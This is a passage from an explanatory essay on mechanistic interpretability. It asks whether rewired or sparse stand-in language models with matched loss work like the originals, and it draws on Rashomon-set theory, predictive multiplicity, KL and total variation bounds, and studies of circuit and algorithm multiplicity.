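The results are different when a model starts out bad at a task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned several models on arithmetic problems that the models mostly got wrong at first. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The connections in this study run between components, whereas the channels in the sparse attention study run between positions in the text, so the numbers aren't comparable. Even so, heads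 persisting while their connections change is not unique to sparse attention.

A second control would be to make two sparse versions of GPT-2 from different random seeds. If they resembled each other no more than they resembled the original, many details of each circuit would be accidents of its training run.

### Softmax linear units

An earlier rewiring shows how a restored loss can mislead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted MLP neurons that each respond to one recognisable thing. They trained new transformers in which the neurons of a layer compete. The usual nonlinear function gives way to

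SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

A neuron with an activation of 4 stays almost unchanged when three others are at zero, but four neurons at 1 each drop to 0.25. A concept represented by one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread thinly over many neurons loses much of it.

The new function made the neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding another LayerNorm after the function brought the loss back to within about 0.01 nats of the ordinary models' in most cases, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters. In blinded tests, evaluators could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gap was smaller in the largest model, at 42% against 33%.

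However, LayerNorm can undo the shrinking because it divides a vector by its own spread. The function turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), and (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). LayerNorm, before applying its learned constants, turns both results into (1, −1, 1, −1). Concepts spread over many neurons could get through as small activations that LayerNorm made large again, and the evaluators looked at the neurons before LayerNorm.

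Elhage and colleagues found signs of this. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". When one of the team sorted about a thousand of its activations, the weak ones after LayerNorm were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. That check was informal and not blinded. The team later lost confidence in the 60% figure because the evaluators had seen only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly.

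Elhage and colleagues suspected that the hidden concepts were essential to achieving the loss and perhaps harder to study than in an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining only part of a network may not remove the pressure to compress many concepts into few neurons, and they see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does.

Sparse attention also constrains only part of the model. The penalty counts open channels, but it doesn't limit how much information each one carries or how much the MLP layers compute. If the loss recovers after most of the channels have closed, some of the computation may have moved into the remaining channels or the MLP layers, where a map of the attention pattern won't show it.

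### Choices open to a builder

It is usually better to build a stand-in from the original's weights, because a head-by-head comparison like the one in the appendix depends on it. Starting from scratch, as with softmax linear units and weight-sparse transformers, leaves more freedom to find a simple solution. Draye and colleagues leave open whether attention that is sparse from the start would produce simpler circuits than attention made sparse afterwards.

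The choice of tolerance depends partly on training time. A tight target can make training slow, and even with the chosen targets, the two models took 7 and 14 days on a single GPU. A looser target speeds up training but allows a larger loss in accuracy, because the multiplier will keep closing gates until the loss reaches the target. It would be better to set the target from the loss of an ordinary copy that had the same extra training. Otherwise a builder can report a tolerance of 0.02 nats when the model's loss is 0.2 nats higher than that copy's.

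Distillation towards the original helps with the same problem. A model trained on the loss alone can offset the loss added by closing gates with what it learns from new data, even if its predictions move away from the original's. The KL term penalizes that movement, but keeping the steps inside the network close to the original's requires another term, like those Gao and colleagues used for the bridges between their sparse and dense models.

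## What an equal loss guarantees and what it leaves open

A loss target selects only for a rewired model that predicts about as well as the original. Many different models may do this, and training produces one of them. The more those models can differ, the less a researcher can infer from a matched loss.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001) used the name Rashomon effect for the existence of many different models that predict about equally well, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. His simplest example is a linear regression that uses any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, so three analysts who each used a different equation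 would disagree about which variables matter.

The effect also occurs in neural networks. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He wrote that models with similar error can differ greatly in form.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. They start from a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*₀ and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss *L* is at most ε above the reference model's:

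*R*(ε) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε}

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, instead measure from the best model in the class, using its loss on the training data. This is now the more common definition. The choice matters when the original is not the best model in the class. Suppose the best model has a loss of 3.00 nats, the original has 3.10, and the tolerance is 0.02. The set measured from the best model includes losses only up to 3.02, which excludes the original, while the set measured from the original includes losses up to 3.12. Loss matching corresponds to the version by Fisher and colleagues, with the original as the reference, except that it also excludes models with a much lower loss than the original.

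Fisher and colleagues used the set to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. They wanted to know how heavily it relies on race and sex, but they could not inspect it. They defined a model's reliance on a variable as its loss after scrambling that variable, divided by its normal loss, so a value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference. They worked out the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in a broad class that predict COMPAS scores fairly well. If at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, COMPAS's own reliance lies in that range. They concluded that race, sex and variables that might substitute for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

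This approach uses a whole set of stand-ins to study the original, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one a researcher happens to train. Nobody knew how to compute the range for neural networks, and Fisher and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally good models make conflicting predictions on individual inputs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures it in two ways. Both compare a baseline model with its competitors, which are all the models in the class whose error rate is at most ε higher than the baseline's.

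- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if someone replaced the baseline with a single competitor.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline.

They illustrate the measures with 100 data points in four groups of 25. Each point has two features that are either 0 or 1, and the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The four best classifiers each get a different group wrong, so they all have an error rate of 25%. Any two of them disagree on the 50 points in the two groups they get wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever one is the baseline, every point has some competitor that disagrees with the baseline about it, so ambiguity is 100%.

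Real data gave less extreme results. Marx and colleagues found the best linear classifier for each of eight datasets about people in the US criminal justice system. On a dataset drawn from COMPAS records, the best classifier misclassified 32.7% of the people in the training data. A competitor with an error rate at most one percentage point higher gave different predictions for 17% of them, and 44% would have received a different prediction from at least one such competitor. This last share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets at the same tolerance.

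These figures come from an exact search for the models that disagree most. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 classifiers the ordinary way, varying only the strength of the penalty on large weights, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Agreement among a few trained alternatives is therefore weak evidence that no disagreeing model exists.

For models that output probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the inputs on which the probability changes by at least a set threshold. This version suits language models better. For example, one could count the positions in a text where the probability of some token changes by 0.1 or more.

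Exact searches are infeasible for large networks, so researchers sample the set by training repeatedly. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, did this with networks that classify medical images. Their main experiments covered five kinds of image and four architectures, with 50 networks for each combination. The networks in each combination started from the same pretrained weights, except for a randomly initialized last layer. In accuracy, 998 of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best network in their combination. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

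The 50% is partly due to a loose standard for counting networks as equally accurate. The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, too few to distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from anything below 17.9%, so some of those networks may have been worse than others. The blood cell figure is smaller but more reliable, because the test set has 3,421 images and the error rates were close to 1%.

### A limit on disagreement between classifiers

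Equal error rates limit how often two classifiers can disagree. When they disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of inputs, and they reach that limit only if they never make a mistake on the same input. Marx and colleagues prove the same result for a competitor whose error rate is slightly higher than the baseline's, by at most ε. The limit is then twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. For the COMPAS data, this limit is 66%, far above the 17% disagreement they found.

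Typical disagreement is lower than the limit. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that separately trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their combined predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. If each network had 10% error, they would disagree about 10% of the time, below the limit of 20%.

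The limit is useful for accurate classifiers but nearly useless for language models, because text can usually continue in several ways and a model's most likely next token is often not the one that follows. Once each model's top choice is wrong half the time, the limit is 100%.

### How far apart two language models can be

A limit based on the loss makes use of the probabilities as well as the top choice. Let *D* stand for the true probabilities with which each token follows each context in some body of text. The expected loss of a model *M* is then the sum of two parts:

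loss of *M* = entropy of *D* + KL(*D*, *M*)

The entropy is the loss of a predictor that always gives the true probabilities. It is above zero because the context doesn't fully determine which of several plausible words a writer will choose. The KL divergence, averaged over contexts, is the model's *excess loss*.

Two models with equal loss on the same text have equal excess loss, so they are equally far from the data. But they can differ from the data in different ways, just as two villages 10 kilometres from a town may be next to each other or up to 20 kilometres apart. A similar argument limits the gap between the models, but it requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. KL divergence does not satisfy it.

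*Total variation distance* has this property. It is half the sum of the differences in probability across all tokens, and it ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. If one model gives "small", "tiny" and "little" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence:

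total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

If each model has an excess loss of *d*, each is at most √(*d*/2) from the data on average. The distance between the models is at most twice that, which is √(2*d*). (Averaging over contexts does no harm, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.)

If each model has an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the two are at most 0.2 apart on average. At 0.5 nats each, the limit is 1, which no two models can exceed anyway. If neither has any excess loss, they must make identical predictions. So a matched loss is stronger evidence of matched predictions the closer both models are to zero excess loss.

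The tolerance of a loss match is different from *d*, a model's distance from a perfect predictor. Draye and colleagues set a target 0.02 nats above GPT-2's loss, which fixed the difference between the two models' losses. *d* is still unknown for both models because nobody knows the entropy of natural text.

However, any better model gives a minimum for the original's excess loss. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers GPT-2's loss on OpenWebText by about 0.25 nats, so the original's excess there is at least that much. If the excess is 0.25 nats, a model with exactly the same loss could still be up to 0.71 away from the original on average. The true excess is probably larger, since bigger models predict the same text better still, and the guarantee is then weaker or absent. Equal loss can't rule out a gap this large, though actual models may be closer.

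### Two contexts with opposite errors

Two models can have exactly the same loss and still make very different predictions. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally common contexts, A and B, each with only one possible next token. The original model gives the correct token a high probability in A and a much lower one in B. The rewired model has these two probabilities swapped, so its average loss is the same.

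| | Original | Rewired model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token in A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the correct token in B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss in A | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Loss in B | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| Aggregate loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two models have exactly the same loss, but their predictions differ. Suppose that in each context both models give the rest of their probability to the same wrong token. The KL divergence from the original to the rewired model is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, in context A, and 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats, in context B. The mean is 0.44 nats, which is more than the loss of either model. A researcher who studied the rewired model to learn why the original is so confident in context A would be studying a model that gives the correct token there a probability of only 0.5.

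The match also depends on the mix of contexts. If A became three times as common as B, the original's loss would fall to 0.25 nats and the rewired model's would rise to 0.55. Measuring the loss separately on different kinds of text would reveal this difference only if the researcher happened to separate A from B.

### Matching the original's predictions instead

The problem in the example is that the loss compares each model with the data and not with the other model. One remedy is to measure the loss on text that the original generates. No model can predict that text better than the original, because the original's own probabilities determine which token comes next. Its excess loss is therefore zero, and the rewired model's excess loss is exactly KL(original, rewired model).

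In the two-context example, suppose the next token now comes from the original's probabilities. The original's loss is then 0.51 nats and the rewired model's is 0.95, a gap of the same 0.44 nats that the ordinary loss did not show. The rewired model can match the original's loss on the original's output only if it makes the same predictions as the original in every context that occurs there.

Distillation, the optional KL term that Draye and colleagues describe, makes the same comparison on ordinary text, so generating text is not essential. It also gives a much better guarantee for the same number of nats, because it measures the gap between the models directly and does not depend on the unknown entropy of the text.

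| Value of *d* in nats | Largest mean distance if each model has an excess loss of *d* | Largest mean distance if KL(original, rewired model) is *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 (no information) | 0.50 |

The advantage is greater than it appears from the table, because a researcher can measure the *d* in the last column but not the *d* in the middle one.

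The two constraints can also conflict during training. Correcting one of the original's mistakes lowers the rewired model's loss but raises its divergence from the original. Divergence is the better constraint for a stand-in, which has to reproduce the original's mistakes, while loss is better for a builder who wants the best predictor.

Even after distillation, the two models' outputs can differ when their average divergence is low. A mean of 0.02 nats could come from a divergence of 2 nats at one position in a hundred and perfect agreement everywhere else. The measure is also asymmetric. If the rewired model gives a probability of 0.01 to a token that the original would never produce, and is otherwise the same, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. With the models in the opposite order, it would be infinite. A rewired model can therefore have a low score and still occasionally produce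 a token that the original never would.

Divergence compares only outputs, so bubble sort and the counting method would have a divergence of zero even though they work differently. Marx and colleagues give a less artificial case from the COMPAS data. They looked for a classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction for one person, and found one that had the same training error as the baseline and agreed with it about more than 99% of people. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 to the baseline's score and 10.3 to the second classifier's. Someone who read the second classifier's weights to find out how the baseline treats young people would get the wrong answer.

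### Why a large set favours interpretable models

Some researchers see the Rashomon set mainly as good news, because if many different models predict equally well, some of them may be simple enough to understand. Rudin (2025) uses this argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* against Breiman's view that accurate models generally have to be complicated.

Semenova and colleagues show that if 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, a simpler class of 526 models drawn from it at random has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. Real simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem uses two other conditions. The loss must change smoothly as a model's predictions change, and every good complex model must have a simple model within some small distance δ. If one can then pick k good complex models that are all more than 2δ apart, there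 are at least k good simple models. A larger and more varied Rashomon set therefore guarantees more good simple models. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of these conditions are hard to check in practice.

The COMPAS program uses more than 130 factors, but three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

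It is less clear that the theory applies to language models. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) focus on tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as medical or criminal records. In her 2025 article, Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise, and she counts language among these. By her definition, a problem is noisy if the same input can have different outcomes, which is true of next-token prediction but not of many other language tasks. She says noise helps because it makes complex models generalize badly, which pushes people towards simpler ones. But this pressure should be weaker with billions of tokens of training data.

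For language models, the better evidence comes from building simpler ones that reach the loss, as the sparse GPT-2 did on short passages.

### Why it warns against reading one model as another

In the COMPAS example, three rules match the program's accuracy, but that is no reason to conclude that the program consists of three rules. In her 2018 paper, Rudin argues that a model trained to imitate another's predictions may use completely different features, even if it imitates them almost perfectly. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made the mistake of assuming otherwise. Its journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated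 with it. A linear model can't reproduce a curved effect of age, so some of that effect may appear in its coefficient for race.

The two arguments are consistent, but they have opposite implications for anyone who wants a stand-in. A larger and more varied Rashomon set is more likely to contain a readable model, but it also gives less reason to expect that model to work like the original. Rudin can accept this because she wants people to deploy the readable model in place of the opaque one, as Madsen and colleagues do with Steerling-8B. The existence of a simpler model does not by itself help someone who has to understand a model already in use.

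### Which members of the set training can reach

The evidence so far shows that very different models can have equal loss, but a rewired model is not a random choice among them. It may closely resemble the original if its builder starts from the original's weights and trains only until the loss recovers.

George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, describe training as defining a probability distribution over the Rashomon set and returning one sample from it. The concentration of that distribution then matters, not the size of the set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise separates the full set from the *empirical Rashomon set*, the part that particular training procedures reach. In the COMPAS figures, the discrepancy is 17% in the full set but 7% among models from ordinary training. The Rashomon set also contains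 near copies of any member. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes how to produce likely members with little computation by switching off random parts of a trained network.

More data may also narrow the range. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained several kinds of model on five tabular datasets and compared which input variables the best ones relied on. The models differed widely when trained on fewer than 128 examples, but converged as the number of examples grew. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which train on far more data. But the study included no neural networks, and two models can rely on the same inputs while processing them differently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differ only in their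 random seed. They found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike late in training, while those of smaller ones never do.

The medical networks show that shared starting weights alone don't guarantee shared predictions. All 50 in each group began with the same pretrained weights below the last layer, and some still disagreed on many images. This isn't a close parallel to rewiring, because those networks had to learn a new task and had no original model for that task to stay near.

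The reply is most convincing for LayerNorm removal, where fine-tuning only has to repair the damage from replacing a varying scale with a constant. It is weaker for sparse attention, because the penalty on open channels is designed to push the model away from how the original works for as long as the loss allows. The low overlap between the sparse GPT-2's open channels and the original's strongest ones is consistent with this. The reply doesn't apply to weight-sparse models trained from scratch, since they never had the original's weights. Any resemblance between those models and the original must come from the data and the task, or from extra training that ties the two networks together.

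## Networks with equal loss that work or behave differently

The size of the Rashomon set would matter little if training always produced the same kind of model. To check this, researchers have trained many networks to the same performance and compared their internal steps and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Small networks can learn it perfectly, so it has become a standard test case for finding out which algorithm a network has learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms.

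Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour face each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and a similar one for the sine. Both require multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input.

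The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. These three pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 390°, the same as 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
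| 10 and 3 | 390°, the same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |

The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, but doubling its direction gives 30 degrees each time. A network can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and a ReLU layer easily computes absolute values. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the angles of the two inputs and a candidate answer, the candidate's logit is

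clock: cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

pizza: |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so a pizza network using only one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for numbers a certain distance apart. A clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

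The strength of attention largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Standard transformers tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with every attention weight fixed at the same value tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and the switch between the two was sharp. Every network in the comparison had 100% validation accuracy. Fixing the attention is a kind of rewiring, so on this account someone who studied the simpler network to learn about the standard one would have described the wrong algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

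McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the two algorithms are versions of one procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are neighbours on one circle, and together the groups single out one number. Networks that share this procedure can still differ in their lower-level circuits.

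Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, the inputs filled the same flat disc, as averaging predicts, whereas the clock algorithm would put them all on the rim. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

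This is strong evidence because it comes partly from the networks in dispute. But those networks still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues compared how an output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The average similarity between the two responses was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how closely one compares them, so the pair is no longer a clean example of unrelated algorithms with equal accuracy.

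### One network, many circuits

Comparing two networks' mechanisms assumes that a researcher can identify both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption on networks small enough to try every possible circuit. The first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations that treat every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

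When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. XOR has only four input combinations, so wrong explanations can easily fit by chance. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has to do far more than that, which may reduce the number further, but it also has far more parts, which may increase it. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

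If one network can yield many circuits, differences between the circuits found in an original model and its rewired version may come from the search rather than the networks. The 40 to 50% overlap between the important heads in GPT-2 and its sparse version is hard to interpret without knowing how much the heads found by two searches of GPT-2 itself would overlap.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia language models. They varied the frequency of the tokens and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most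 kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected that difference.

Other differences between circuits are real. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks in three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested the circuit from each variant on the other. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one object. A circuit that recovered 93% of a model's preference for the right answer when the question was about the first object recovered only 27% when it was about the eighth. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026)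 also reports that circuits found using different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable.

These results are compatible because changing a token's frequency may leave the computation unchanged, whereas changing its position in a list alters it. In each case, running a circuit on the other condition's inputs was more informative than counting shared connections.

A model may also have several ways to produce the same change in its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models questions such as who the main character's enemy is in *The Lion King*. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This often changed the answer, here from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of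 the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A rewiring that removes redundancy might keep one such subset and discard the other.

### Equal test scores, different generalisation

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer differed.

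On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. The copies' accuracy on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66%.

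In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pretrained weights. Within each group, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points for ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated images and 1.9 points for BiT on images with altered contrast.

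The team also measured disagreement on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Model and images | Average error | Images on which a pair disagrees | Disagreement divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

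Disagreement among the copies rose greatly on ObjectNet, but mostly in line with the number of errors, so much of the increase came from harder images. The spread in accuracy on altered images is better evidence that the copies had learned different things, because they were all tested on the same images.

By contrast, the newer *PolyPythias* (2025) finds language modelling largely stable across random seeds, with some exceptions. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and compares performance on other tasks, internal representations and the course of training. This setup is closer to a rewired language model than BERT learning a new task from a narrow dataset. But stable average results don't rule out failures like the one McCoy and colleagues found, which appeared only on specially built sentences.

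### Equal pretraining loss, different representations

The studies above match models on accuracy. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, matched language models on loss. They used text generated by artificial grammars, so they could calculate its entropy, which is unknown for natural language, and train models until their loss was almost equal to it.

Researchers trained one transformer in the usual way and another with an extra objective that made its internal activity less useful for other tasks while keeping the loss the same. As an extreme case, they considered a lookup table whose internal activity is only the list of correct probabilities. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's activity to identify hidden grammatical categories.

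| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained models have excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality their predictions differ by at most 0.13 on average in total variation distance. Loss therefore guarantees similar predictions here, yet the ordinary model's activity was nearly seven percentage points more useful on both tasks. The lookup table, which predicts perfectly, did worst. The gap between the trained models is partly artificial, because the team designed the extra objective to create it, but matching the loss did not prevent it.

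Even without sabotage, larger models did better on the other tasks than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, and models kept improving on those tasks after their loss had levelled off. Liu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that among solutions with equal loss, the randomness in training moves a model towards *flatter* ones, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

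A rewired model may likewise keep changing internally after its loss has recovered, which is a reason not to train a stand-in longer than necessary. However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to models such as GPT-2, which are much further from the lowest possible loss.

### The case for convergence

Many researchers expect networks trained on similar data to form similar circuits, an idea called the *universality hypothesis*. For example, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence appear in many language models. Makou and colleagues also cite the indirect-object circuit that Pythia models share, and *successor heads*, which recur across model families and turn an item such as "Monday" into the next in its series.

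In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a version of the hypothesis for whole representations. They suggested that as models grow, they come to represent the similarities between things in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. They argued that few solutions work well across many tasks, and that larger models are better able to find them. Méloux and colleagues provide some support for this, having found fewer explanations for tiny networks that learned more functions. Fehlauer and colleagues provide some too, having found that the predictions of larger language models grow more alike late in training.

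The strongest reply is that convergence has so far been found in only parts of a network. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs in different models. Sun and Toneva found low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia, which suggests that different model families can use different mechanisms even for the same task. They found more similarity for some pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, but could not explain it.

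The hypothesis also assumes that networks are free to find the same solution, and rewiring limits that freedom. A penalty on open attention channels or nonzero weights may steer training away from the usual solution, so two sparse models could come to resemble each other without resembling the original. Even if ordinary models did become more alike with scale, a rewired model would need its own test.

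### Does a rewired model inherit the mechanism?

A model that starts from the original's weights is more likely to keep the original's mechanisms than one trained from scratch. In the fine-tuning study by Chhabra and colleagues, for example, GPT-2's circuit for naming the indirect object survived. Prakash and colleagues (2024) compared a Llama model with versions fine-tuned on tasks including arithmetic, and found that all of them used largely the same circuit to track which object was in which box. The fine-tuned models did better at this mainly because they handled information about the object's position better.

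The BERT copies also started from identical pretrained weights, so a shared starting point does not guarantee that two models work the same way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on how the copies differ. Some used sentence structure, while others relied on something close to a list of the words present. The two groups lay in separate *basins* of the loss. Mixing the weights of two models from the same basin gives another model with low loss, but the loss rises on the way from one basin to another.

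In 2023, Lubana and colleagues defined two image classifiers as mechanistically similar if both ignore the same changes to the input, such as a different background. They argue that two models rely on different mechanisms if the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. They also found that a model can still depend on a misleading cue after ordinary fine-tuning on data meant to remove that dependence.

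Whether a mechanism survives further training probably depends on what that training rewards. BERT had to learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the training examples could be fitted in more than one way. The original Llama model could already keep track of the boxes, so fine-tuning could improve a circuit that already worked. A rewired language model also keeps its old task, which makes it more likely to inherit the original's circuits unless a penalty, such as the one on open channels, pushes training away from them.

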